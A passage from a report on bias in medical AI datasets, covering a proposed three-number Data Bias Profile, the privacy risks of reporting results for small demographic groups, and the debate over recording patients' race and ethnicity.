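Wrong labels did the most harm where the rest of the data revealed a person's group, because a model that cannot distinguish the groups spreads the error across everyone. In a dataset on reoffending, other details predicted race with a score of only 0.69, and changing every positive label for Black defendants did not significantly widen the gap.

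The Data Bias Profile, which the team proposes adding to dataset documentation, therefore consists of three numbers:

- Representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. For ChestXray14, with 54% men, it is 0.08.
- Separation difference compares how well a model distinguishes positive from negative cases in each group and between the groups. A high value is a warning of biased labels.
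- Proxy strength is how well a model can guess a person's group from the rest of the data.

The first number comes from a composition table, but the other two require training models. A curator who publishes all three has therefore measured signs of bias. Under STANDING Together's item 1.3a, by contrast, curators should identify known or expected sources of bias, and the item does not specify any measurement.

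The profile is still a prototype. It handles only two groups at a time, and nobody has established what value should cause concern. It also cannot distinguish a wrong label from a real difference in disease between groups. Its label measure may miss a fault like the one in the cost algorithm, because it compares how well a model separates cases in each group. Gulamali and colleagues compared three labels and found that models predicted each about equally well for Black and White patients, although two of the labels were biased. A small difference between groups is therefore weak evidence that the labels are sound, and the curator would still need to explain what each label stands for.

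Ceccon and colleagues also recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing before using any of it for training. This makes sense for a group as small as the Asian patients in MIMIC-III, but it requires a record of which patients belong to the group.

### When a small group is also identifiable

Every study described here relied on knowing the race, sex or skin tone of individual patients. Releasing those details increases the risk of re-identification, especially for the small groups whose results are already the least certain.

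Where that risk is too high, STANDING Together's item 1.2c recommends totals instead. Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, and a model finds 80 of them. Fifty patients belong to one ethnic group, and five of those have the disease. Users who receive only the totals cannot tell how many of the five the model missed, so its sensitivity in that group could be anything from 0% to 100%.

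Merging small groups is a milder measure. It may be necessary if a curator has promised k-anonymity, and it makes estimates more precise. In the MIMIC-III example, combining the Black, Hispanic and Asian patients would give about 139 deaths in the test set and a margin of error of 7 percentage points. But if the model predicted 80% of deaths among Black and Hispanic patients and only 50% among Asian patients, the combined figure would be about 75%. The developer could easily attribute the 5-point shortfall to chance because it is within the margin of error.

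Researchers also merge groups for statistical reasons. Martin and colleagues had only 13 patients with very light skin, so they combined them with the "light" group in their tables and said so. Alderman and colleagues consider it good practice to provide both the original and the merged categories, but a curator who merged groups to protect patients cannot publish the original categories without undoing the protection.

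A third option is for the curator to keep the individual details and run the tests. Users would submit a model and receive its results for each group, with margins of error. This preserves most of the information, but someone has to maintain the service for as long as people use the dataset. The curator would also have to withhold results for the smallest groups. For example, if a report listed one Asian woman over 80 and one death in that group, anyone who knew she was in the test set would learn that she had died.

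The documentation should state which groups the curator merged or withheld, and whether the reason was privacy or small numbers. Alderman and colleagues also ask curators to document how they assessed the identification risk and to justify the steps they took. Users could then see that a missing result means nobody outside can check the model for that group, and would not mistake it for a pass.

### Whether to record race and ethnicity

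Some objections to recording race go beyond privacy. American medicine has roots in scientific racism and eugenics, and Rostamzadeh and colleagues note that beliefs about racial susceptibility to disease persist. They quote the scholar Dorothy Roberts, who argues that describing social inequities in biological terms "makes them seem natural". A "race" column can encourage this. If Black patients in a dataset have worse outcomes, a developer may treat race as the cause and overlook poverty, discrimination or poor access to care, which the dataset may not record.

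Many medical societies have acted on similar concerns by moving to take race out of clinical algorithms, according to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*. In 2023, for example, a panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society decided against considering race and ethnicity in lung diagnosis, where Black patients had disproportionately gone undiagnosed.

The argument for recording race is that researchers cannot measure unequal treatment without it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues call access to demographic information critical for testing whether models are fair, and cite the especially high COVID-19 death rates among Indigenous, Pacific Islander and Black people in the United States. The cost algorithm strongly supports this view. Its makers had excluded race, and Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the bias only because the hospital had recorded patients' self-reported race.

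The two positions are partly compatible because the medical societies object to using race in a diagnosis, not to keeping it for checks. A curator can record race for testing and advise against using it as an input. Race should be self-reported where possible.

Checks also depend on which questions the documentation includes. The main text of the Healthsheet paper includes a question on whether results differ between demographic groups, but the form in the appendix omits it. A curator who filled in that form could describe every group's share of the data without reporting any results by group.

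The curator should also record a more direct measure where one exists. Skin tone explains errors in oximeter readings better than ethnicity does. Distance from the hospital or type of insurance may be more informative about missed appointments than skin tone or ethnicity. But these measures cannot replace race entirely, since two patients with the same skin tone, address and insurance may still receive different treatment because of how a doctor perceives them.
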